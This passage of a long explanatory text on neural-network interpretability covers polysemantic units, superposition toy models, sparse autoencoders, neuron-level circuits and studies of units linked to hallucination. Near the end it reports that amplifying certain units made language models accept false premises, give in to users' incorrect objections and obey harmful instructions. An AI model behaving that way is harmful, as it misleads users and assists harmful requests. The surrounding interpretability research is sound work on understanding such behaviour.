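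The patterns also depended on which sentences the researchers searched. In questions from the website Quora, unit 221 responded most to people asking what a song meant. In passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. On average, the researchers found 2.5 different patterns per unit across the four collections.

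Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The highest-scoring sentences along any direction therefore tend to be close together and have something in common, even if the direction doesn't represent what they share. Similarly, the northernmost villages of Italy are mostly German-speaking, but people in Denmark, which is further north, mostly speak Danish.

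Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the units' top-ten lists. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed that 1%, and even when they removed 10%.

Some patterns did hold across all four collections. The researchers divided each collection into five equal groups by a unit's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For 1.6% of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more frequent with higher activation in all four collections, or steadily less frequent in all four. If the orderings were random and independent, this would happen for about one pair in 100 million. So BERT does have directions with a consistent meaning, but the researchers didn't run this count on random directions, so it can't show that units are more meaningful than other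 directions.

### A small advantage in the residual stream

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a much larger test on 12 language models from six families. They used the matching procedure Khosla and colleagues developed to compare each model's residual stream with other models, with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and with linguistic features.

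| Average correlation with the best match | Units | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units of another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Voxels, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Voxels, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

For linguistic features, the advantage of units over rotated axes ranged from 0.018 for judgements of grammar to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people associate a word with each sense, such as sight or smell. Between nine and all 12 of the models showed this advantage for each kind of linguistic feature, and every model's units matched the brain scans better than its rotated axes did. The result also held for Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

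The difference is also very small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7.3% of the variation in the other model's unit, and a correlation of 0.25 for about 6.3%. By this measure, an interpreter would lose little by studying random directions in the residual stream instead of single units. BERT's annotators could hardly have detected a difference of this size.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that best matched each target. In all 12 models, it matched better than the units did on every comparison, and by a wide margin when the targets were other models or linguistic features. They therefore call the units' axes "partially canonical", meaning better than chance but far from the best available. For linguistic features, one shared rotation did about as well as a separate rotation for each. This is not very surprising, because these tests involved only 23 labels and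 ratings, while even the smallest models have 768 axes. A rotation that suits 23 features needn't suit the thousands of others that a model may represent.

According to de Varda and colleagues, units in vision networks and the sensory cortex come much closer to the best possible alignment than those in language models. They suggest that language may require the same activations to carry grammar, word meaning and discourse at once, which would favour mixed axes. But vision networks and language models also differ in whether a nonlinear function acts on the axes. Comparing a language model's residual stream with its other layers would help separate these explanations.

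The small advantage of units in the residual stream mostly comes from training. In five sizes of the Pythia model, the units' average advantage over rotated axes was 0.003 before training, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Adam, the standard method for training language models, may be one cause, because it scales each weight's update separately. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), ordinary gradient descent moves the weights along that gradient, whichever axes are used. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it moves the weights along (1, 1) instead. If the axes were rotated so that the gradient was (5, 0), Adam would move the weights along the gradient. Training with Adam therefore depends on the choice of axes even where the network's design does not.

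Adam could act through the weights that carry information from the model's MLP layers into the residual stream. If a few MLP units supply most of the input to one entry in the stream, that entry may take on their tuning. De Varda and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it. If they are right, the better place to look for meaningful units is the MLP layers, where a nonlinear function applied to each unit gives the unit axes a special role. Even there, a unit can carry more information about a feature than a random direction does and still respond to several unrelated things.

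## Units that respond to several unrelated things

Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. In *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues give it as their example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated features. The images they generated for the unit showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common feature. They therefore rejected the idea that it responds to something cats and cars share but people overlook, such as two round, shiny shapes side by side. Generated images can mislead, but it is hard to think of anything a cat's leg and the front of a car have in common that thousands of other things don't have too.

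Such units seem to be common in language models too. A forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per unit in a small language model. The average doesn't show how many of those patterns were unrelated. For example, "press conference" and "news briefing" could count as two patterns even though they arguably share a meaning. The post also cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who found many polysemantic units in the Pythia models. A combination of a few of these units often isolated a concept that no single unit did.

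Polysemantic units make a network's weights much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and an interpreter can't examine them separately.

### One broad meaning or several

A single label can describe a unit that responds to very different pictures. For example, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Over three layers, each pathway inhibits the other, and then both excite units that respond to dog heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call any unit that responds to several distinct cases multifaceted, and call it polysemantic only if the cases are unrelated.

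People can disagree about whether things are unrelated, so it helps to test any proposed connection between them. If a unit responds to cats and cars because it detects "things found in a driveway", it should also respond to bicycles and dustbins. If it responds to neither, that would count against the driveway label.

*PURE* (2024) splits a polysemantic unit into purer ones by identifying the different circuits in earlier layers that activate it. But separate circuits don't prove that a unit is polysemantic, because some units that detect only dog heads have them too.

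The best guide to a unit's role is probably how later layers use its activation. If they treat a left-facing and a right-facing dog the same way, "dog head" describes the unit's role. If a later cat unit has a positive weight from 4e:55 and a negative weight from a wheel unit, the network is separating two meanings that 4e:55 mixes.

### Five features in two units

Olah and colleagues noticed this kind of mixing while studying how InceptionV1 detects cars. One layer has a unit that responds to windows above wheels and to little else. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. The researchers suggested that this saves units, and that it works because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can still distinguish the two.

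In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nelson Elhage and colleagues tested whether training really produces such an arrangement. Their network squeezes a list of feature values x into a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to reconstruct the list:

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer, Wᵀ uses the same directions to read the features back, and b is a list of constants. The researchers generated the feature values, setting each to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise to a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

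One network had to represent five features with two hidden units. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important ones in directions at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Let the five features be cat, car, tree, boat and clock, in that order around the circle:

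| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| car | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| tree | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| clock | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The network reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adding the results. If only a cat is present, the activations are (1, 0). The readout for "cat" is 1, but "car" and "clock" each get 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, although neither is present. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and setting negative results to zero removes both false signals. This reduces the "cat" readout to 0.69, and dividing by 0.69 restores it to 1. The trained network subtracts using the constants b and rescales using slightly larger weights.

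The threshold has a price. A half-hidden cat with a value of 0.3 disappears along with the false signals. Worse errors occur when two features are present at once:

| Present | Cat | Car | Tree | Boat | Clock | After threshold and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | cat 1.00 |
| cat and car | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | cat 1.45, car 1.45 |
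| cat and tree | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | car 0.45 |

When a cat and a car are present together, the network detects both but overestimates them. When a cat and a tree are present together, it misses both and detects a car instead. The three-cell code in the eight-object example made a similar error when it represented a key and a shoe together as a lamp.

These mistakes matter little if the features are rare. Suppose each feature is either fully present or absent, and is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together on only 2.3% of inputs. If the network used each unit for one feature and ignored the other three, it would miss at least one feature on 14% of inputs. For features present on 1% of inputs, the figures are 0.1% and 3%.

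Shi and colleagues analyze an even simpler case, in which two features share one unit. The unit's activation is the first feature minus the second, so a positive value means the first is present and a negative value means the second is. If both are present, they cancel and the network detects neither. When each feature is present with probability p, this happens with probability p², and the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is 50 times smaller. A fairer comparison replaces the missing feature with its average value, which lowers the error of storing one feature to p(1 − p). Sharing is then better only if p is below one third.

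Elhage and colleagues found that their network needs the threshold to store more features than it has units. A purely linear version never does so, because it can't remove the false signals.

The experiment shows that training can produce superposition in a network built to reconstruct features that the researchers had made rare and mostly independent. It doesn't show that superposition explains unit 4e:55. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

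### What a single unit looks like under superposition

In the pentagon, an activation of 0.31 in the first unit could come from a car, a clock or a faint cat. An experimenter who recorded only that unit couldn't tell which, and would probably call it a cat unit because the images that activate it most would all show cats. The car feature is mostly in the second unit and partly in the first, so a search for the car unit would find only part of the feature.

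Ablation also gives confusing results. Fixing the first unit at zero removes the cat completely, as expected from the unit's label, but it also changes the tree's activations from (−0.81, 0.59) to (0, 0.59). Given a tree, the network now outputs 0.36 for "car" and only 0.05 for "tree". Testing this unit on pictures of trees would therefore show that it matters a great deal for recognising them, even though trees give it one of its lowest values.

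The pentagon could sit at any angle, because nothing in this network acts on each hidden unit separately. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version, with ten features and five hidden units, that applies max(0, z) to every hidden unit.

| How often each feature is present | Units with one feature | Units that share | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| about 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
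| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

As the features become rarer, more units become polysemantic, starting with those that hold the less important features. In the middle rows, clean and polysemantic units share a layer, so finding a few clean units is weak evidence about the rest. In the last row, each feature activates a pair of units. Five units form exactly ten pairs, and each unit belongs to four of them. This is the same scheme as the sparse code in which cells A and B stood for a cup and cells A and C for a key.

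The rows show the best of 1,000 networks trained at each setting, so a typical run might look less tidy. The researchers also note that the hidden units' nonlinearity didn't help with this task, and that the networks bypassed it where possible.

### Other ways to get a polysemantic unit

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define polysemanticity as one unit encoding several features because the model has a limited number of units. This definition includes a cause, but a unit can respond to unrelated things even when the model has enough units to give each feature its own.

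One way is rotation, which mixed the fur and wheel units without making the two features' directions overlap.

A unit can also come to respond to several unrelated features by accident. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with at least as many units as features. The random weights at the start of training can leave several features closest to the same unit, and training that favours sparse activations or adds noise can keep them there. As a rough estimate, if 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 100 units, about 26 units would have two or more features and 37 would have none. With 1,000 units, about five pairs of features would still share a unit.

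Scherlis and colleagues asked a different question, which is how a network should divide limited room among its features. Shi and colleagues explain that they measured a feature's share, or capacity, as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² ≈ 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 0.4, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of units.

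In one model of how a network divides its capacity among features, the most important features each get a full capacity of 1, the least important get none, and those in between may share. Sharing is worthwhile only if a feature's kurtosis, the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its average square, is above 3. For a feature that is 1 or −1 equally often and zero the rest of the time, the kurtosis is 1/p, where p is how often it isn't zero, so a feature present on 5% of inputs has a kurtosis of 20. This account is more a theory of which features will share than a rival to superposition. The exact threshold of 3 holds only for the model's error measure and for independent features.

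Rotation, crowding and accident predict different things:

| Cause | More features than units? | Many more units in the layer | Retraining from new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | not needed | mixing can continue | new mixtures |
| Crowding | yes | mixing declines | some groupings recur |
| Accident at the start | not needed | some mixing remains | different features share |

The prediction that the same features will share units when a network is retrained comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. In its toy models, features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, and features that always occurred together tended to be perpendicular. If cats and cars shared a unit in most retrained copies of InceptionV1, the pairing would probably not be an accident.

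Shi and colleagues complicate this prediction with a more recent report that, in some toy models, correlated features form clusters and help to reconstruct one another. An experimenter would therefore need to measure how often features occur together before predicting which ones will share a unit.

The most direct evidence for crowding would be a count showing that a layer holds more recoverable features than units. Shi and colleagues propose dividing this count by the number of units to measure superposition. The pentagon would score 2.5 if its features were rare enough. In a trained network, however, nobody has a list of the features to count.

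InceptionV1 separates cars from dogs in one layer, then spreads the car feature across units in the next layer that also respond to dogs. This is good evidence against the idea that the network mixes the two because it can't separate them. However, the next layer's starting weights could have placed the car feature on dog units by accident, so the evidence doesn't establish Olah and colleagues' conclusion that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate". According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in trained models.

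### Measuring polysemanticity

Most early reports of polysemantic units relied on people inspecting images. Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to replace this with a score in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each unit in two of its later stages. They then used CLIP's outputs to sort the patches into two to five groups by similarity.

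The index combines three measurements:

- Separation compares distances within and between groups. If a patch is on average 0.2 from its own group and 0.5 from the nearest other group, it scores (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6.
- Label match measures how well the groups line up with the photographs' class labels.
- Nameability measures how much better CLIP's best description of each group fits than its second-best.

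Gupta and Kumar compared each of the three measurements with 20 randomised versions and converted it to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. They then multiplied the three numbers, so a unit at chance on all three scores 0.5³ = 0.125.

In the later stage, real units scored higher than randomised ones 98.7% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret. Gupta and Kumar write that they randomised the separation score by rotating all of a unit's CLIP outputs together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the score should have stayed almost the same, yet they report that separation alone distinguished real units from randomised ones perfectly. Perhaps their program did something different from what they describe.

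A unit can also score high without responding to unrelated features. Suppose a dog unit's top patches fall into one group of poodles and another of retrievers. The unit would score high because the groups are well separated, match the class labels and are easy to name, although "dog" describes both. The index can also miss polysemantic units. It uses only the 50 strongest responses, which for the invented clock unit would all be to clocks, and Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that it may miss mixing at moderate activations.

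Gupta and Kumar's own checks suggest that the ranking of units is not robust, although they consider it so. When they used 40 of the 50 patches, the new ranking correlated only about 0.42 with the original. When they changed the part of CLIP that processes text, the new nameability scores correlated 0.21 with the first set. The index is therefore a weak basis for calling any particular unit polysemantic, but it may still be useful for comparing whole layers. Units in the later stage scored clearly higher than those in the earlier one, with a median above three quarters of the earlier stage's scores.

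They also tested ten high-scoring units by replacing the most exciting patch in a photograph that strongly excited the unit and measuring the change in activation. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on their scale. A patch from an unrelated unit or from the unit's other group lowered it.

The drop with the other group's patches is a problem for their interpretation. Those patches were also among the 50 that excite the unit most, so if the unit has two independent causes, they should excite it about as much as the original did. The surroundings might explain the drop, since a patch of leaves pasted between stone columns is an unusual image. Showing each patch on a plain grey background would test this. The experiment shows that patches from the original's group excite the unit in that photograph, but it provides little evidence that the unit has two separate meanings.

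There is still no good estimate of how common polysemantic units are. Gupta and Kumar set no cut-off, so their index doesn't give a percentage. Goh and colleagues' figure of 18% polysemantic units for CLIP came from only 50 units, so the true share could be from about 10% to 31%. For large language models, Elhage and colleagues thought units that respond to only one thing were rare. These judgements used different standards, so comparing them can't show whether language models have more polysemantic units than image networks.

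### Mixing that helps and mixing that hurts

Mixed selectivity in brain cells can be useful in itself, as it was in the exclusive-or task, but in the pentagon the combination of a cat and a tree only produces a mistake.

The two cases differ in their inputs. Every trial of the task includes a picture and a rule, so the cells always have a combination to represent. In the pentagon, most features are absent most of the time, and the code works because features rarely occur together.

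Mixing is also a disadvantage in the brain if later cells need information about each stimulus separately. Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma, who modelled cells that respond to a mixture of two stimuli and calculated how accurately a readout could recover each one. Under their assumptions, mixing reduced accuracy more than halving the cells' responses or doubling their variability did. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks whose answer depends on the combination of stimuli, such as exclusive-or.

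Artificial networks can use shared units for calculation as well as storage. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of many rare features, which could be positive or negative. Computing each absolute value separately takes two units per feature, one for each sign. The trained network had fewer hidden units than features, so features shared units. Where a shared unit would have produced a false output, another unit sometimes cancelled it, and the final max(0, z) step removed what was left. Each output still depended on only one feature, so sharing saved units even though the task didn't require combining features.

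Hänni and colleagues proposed a design closer to mixed selectivity. As Shi and colleagues describe it, each unit receives input from a random set of on-off features and fires when at least two of them are present. One unit might respond to a cat with a tree, a cat with a clock, or a tree with a clock, so its activation alone is ambiguous. A readout detects a cat with a tree by averaging all the units connected to both.

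Suppose each unit has a 10% probability of being connected to any given feature. When a cat and a tree are present, every unit connected to both has an activation of 1, so the average activation of these units is 1. When a cat and a clock are present instead, only the tenth of these units that are also connected to the clock fire, so the average is 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases. Although every unit is polysemantic, together they identify combinations that would otherwise each need a separate unit.

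This is a design, not something researchers found in a trained network. Hänni and colleagues also showed that a readout can detect every pair of features in suitable random, untrained layers, so detecting "cat with a tree" in a layer doesn't show that the network uses that combination.

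## Units and learned features in language models

GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 units in its MLP layers. At ten minutes per unit, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to describe them all. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write the descriptions.

GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a unit, along with the unit's activation on each word or part of a word, and wrote a short description of what activated it. It then used the description to predict the unit's activations on passages shown without them. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

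According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and the method worked less well on larger models. The descriptions also cover only what activates a unit. A unit that responds to full stops would get the same description whether it makes a capital letter more likely next or helps to count sentences.

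### Whether the descriptions hold

Huang, Geiger and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) that each score depends on only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the unit responds only to "2000". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%, so this partly wrong description would almost always get a perfect score.

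The researchers tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 units whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each unit, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the description. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the unit and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit. On average, a unit was active on 64% of the examples that fit its description, and only 50% of the examples that activated it fit the description. A "days of the week" unit, for instance, responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

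These tests show only what the units respond to. To test whether the model uses them, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another. If certain units carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They tried this with groups of units described as responding to numbers, verbs, times or places. Except for the number units, those chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as units chosen at random.

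Units whose measured activations closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects. So the model had units that mattered for these tasks, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor way to find them. However, these effects came from changing hundreds of units at a time. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single unit changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

Newer methods address some of these problems. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a description into several conditions, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also allows more than one concept per unit. *ADAG* (2026) describes both the text that activates a unit and the continuations that the unit makes more or less likely. But most methods still give each unit a single description, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025).

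### Sparse autoencoders

A better description can't make a polysemantic unit respond to only one thing. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for directions in a layer that might each have a single meaning. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, explain how it works. Let h be the list of a layer's activations at one word. The encoder turns h into a much longer list, 32 times as long in their case, then keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

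z = TopK(W_e h + b_e).

The decoder uses the remaining entries, typically a few dozen, to reconstruct the original activations:

ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

Each column of W_d is the direction of one learned feature, and the matching entry of z gives that feature's strength. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖².

Other versions replace the TopK step with a penalty in the loss, λ Σ |zᵢ|, which pushes most entries to zero. Without a sparsity constraint, the autoencoder could copy each activation into its own entry and reconstruct h perfectly without learning anything useful.

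The pentagon, which stores five features in two units, shows both what this method can recover and how it can fail. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the five correct directions and keeps only one entry. Given a cat, with activations (1, 0), it keeps the "cat" entry and reconstructs the activations exactly. Given a cat and a tree together, with activations (0.19, 0.59), it keeps "car" at 0.62. This also reconstructs the activations exactly, since 0.62 × (0.31, 0.95) = (0.19, 0.59), so minimizing the loss would not correct the mistake. The wrong answer would also score better in the penalty version, because one entry of 0.62 is penalized less than two entries of 1. Such coincidences should be much rarer in a layer with thousands of units.

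In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer to address polysemantic units. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that researchers who extended Bills's description method to autoencoder features found them more monosemantic and easier to interpret than MLP units. Anthropic later trained an autoencoder with 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One of its features was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

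Some of the advantage may come from the sheer number of entries. If an autoencoder has 32 entries for every unit, each entry can cover a narrower range of text, and a narrow pattern is easier to put into words.

### Old problems with new features

Researchers often name these features the way they used to name units. In *SAGE* (2025), a language model bases its first explanations of a feature on the ten text segments that activate the feature most. The segments come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of features. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's descriptions follow Bills's method, although newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can write them. Even a better model can't describe what the top segments leave out, such as the invented clock unit's many weaker responses.

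The pressure towards few active entries can also make a feature fail to activate in obvious cases, a problem called absorption. Suppose a model represents "dog" and "poodle" in two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a passage about a poodle activates both at strength 1. An autoencoder with one entry for each direction represents the passage with two active entries, whose strengths add up to 2. If the poodle entry's direction changes to point halfway between the two, that entry can represent the passage alone, with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower. The "dog" entry then doesn't activate on poodles, but its top passages would all be about dogs, so they wouldn't reveal the gap.

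A larger autoencoder may also split "dog" into separate entries for poodles, retrievers and terriers. This makes each description more precise, but a researcher who wants to remove the model's concept of a dog has to find all of these entries. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can score well on standard evaluations despite splitting a feature this way. Barez and colleagues also list instability as a known problem, meaning that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features.

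A more serious challenge to the scores comes from a 2026 experiment, described by Shi and colleagues, in which Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The experiment is the same kind of control as looking for face units in an untrained AlexNet. It means that a good score on those evaluations is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses, though it doesn't show that trained features are meaningless.

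Simpler methods trained on labelled examples also often outperform sparse autoencoders, according to two 2025 studies, one by Kantamneni and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues. A developer who wants to detect insults and has a thousand labelled examples can fit one direction to them. This takes less compute than learning millions of features, and it does not rely on one of those features corresponding to insults.

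Defenders of learned features can reply that this comparison favours cases where researchers already know what to look for. Labelled examples of insults won't reveal a feature that nobody thought to label. Shi and colleagues also conclude that learned features, despite their problems, have been useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

Solinsky and Pakhomov directly tested whether language models use features for grammatical number. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, they found features for plural nouns, plural subjects and plural verbs. Removing these features made the model produce singular verbs after plural subjects such as "the men in the park". Features for singular nouns and verbs had weaker effects, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. Results were similar in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. In Pythia-70M, some of the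 features that activate on plural nouns did not affect the verb.

### Circuits made of ordinary units

Many researchers switched to autoencoders because they believed units were too polysemantic to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to units. Arora and Wu work with Transluce, a research organisation that also produces automated descriptions of units.

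Earlier comparisons had usually measured an MLP layer's output, after a matrix had mixed the units' activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, where de Varda and colleagues had suggested looking for meaningful units.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", which require the verb to agree with the subject. For each unit, they estimated how much its activation contributed to the correct verb's lead over the wrong one. They kept the units with the largest contributions, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured

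faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m is the correct verb's lead with only the chosen units working normally, with none of them, or with the full model. For example, if the lead is 6 in the full model, 0 with no units working and 5.4 with the chosen units, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated the chosen units and left the others alone, to check that the model's preference for the correct verb disappeared.

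Using activations instead of mixed outputs made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating contributions as well, about 200 units, counted separately at each word position, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of units were then as small and as faithful as circuits made of autoencoder features. Both tests measure whether the model uses the units, so this is much stronger evidence than a good description of what they respond to. But a small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because every unit that helps control the verb could also respond to unrelated subjects.

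In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a chat-trained version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 units that contributed substantially to the answer. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

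The researchers then rescaled one "say a capital" unit across 50 similar questions. In most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no comparable effect of a single unit in GPT-2 XL, but their test was stricter because copying an activation had to produce one specific new answer.

The clarity of the Dallas explanation also depends on which units the researchers selected. They chose 23, only 9% of those that contributed substantially, partly because the units' descriptions made sense. The changes in the answers show that these units matter, but not that the other 234 would fit the same explanation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many units for a person to interpret easily.

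### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make units easier to interpret by training small transformers on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a feature over many other units.

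In "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits", Gao et al. (2025) trained language models in which most weights were forced to be zero. They made 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other unit at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance, so the models used them.

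The quotation circuit has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. Ten years earlier, Karpathy and colleagues had found a unit that tracked quotations, but they hadn't traced its connections in this way.

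In another circuit, the model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten symbols but only 0.02 over 100, so the researchers predicted that long lists would cause errors. The model did close nested lists incorrectly when they were long enough, which is strong evidence for this explanation because it correctly predicted a new mistake. Long lists caused the same mistake in similarly capable ordinary models.

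These results show that training can produce units with clear roles, but not that units in ordinary models usually have them. The researchers interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple. Some units still had several roles, especially in more complex tasks. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect the method to produce frontier models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many individual weights in such models have clear roles, far more than in ordinary models.

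### Units tied to hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that a handful of units in ordinary models are linked to hallucination, a general kind of failure in which a model gives a plausible but false answer. They measured how much each MLP unit contributed to its layer's output when the model answered trivia questions correctly and incorrectly. They then trained a classifier to predict hallucination from these contributions, using a penalty that left most units with a weight of zero.

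The classifier kept fewer than one unit in 1,000 for each of the six models. The table compares its accuracy with that of classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen units.

| Accuracy, selected / random units | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% / 61.7% | 75.5% / 59.4% | 91.1% / 80.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% / 62.0% | 71.0% / 56.0% | 71.9% / 56.9% |
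| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% / 56.1% | 66.0% / 52.9% | 43.1% / 50.6% |

This part of the study tests only how the units respond, not whether the models use them, and in one case the selected units did worse than random ones. To test whether the models use the units, the researchers multiplied the units' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to a user's incorrect objections and obey harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the units drive a general tendency to comply and don't just encode factual errors.

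Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested these claims in two Gemma models. They again predicted hallucination from a few units, very well on biomedical questions but only modestly on questions people had typed into a search engine. Across three sets of questions, however, 19 of the 22 units selected in Gemma 3 4B had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unit the classifier had not selected.

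Such correlations make the choice of units partly arbitrary. Suppose units A and B always have the same activation. Weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) then give identical predictions, and a penalty on the sum of the weights is 2 for all three. Small variations in the data can therefore determine which unit the classifier keeps. A penalty on the squared weights would be 4, 4 and 2, so the classifier would tend to use both units. When Cavus and colleagues switched to squared weights, at most a quarter of the originally selected units remained among the top-ranked ones. Resampling the trivia data also changed the selection. The average overlap score was 0.47, which means that two sets of ten units would share about six.

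Switching the units off had small effects. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2% in Gemma, and accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7% in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so a less compliant model could score lower because it refused more often, even if switching off units that cause hallucination led it to give fewer false answers.

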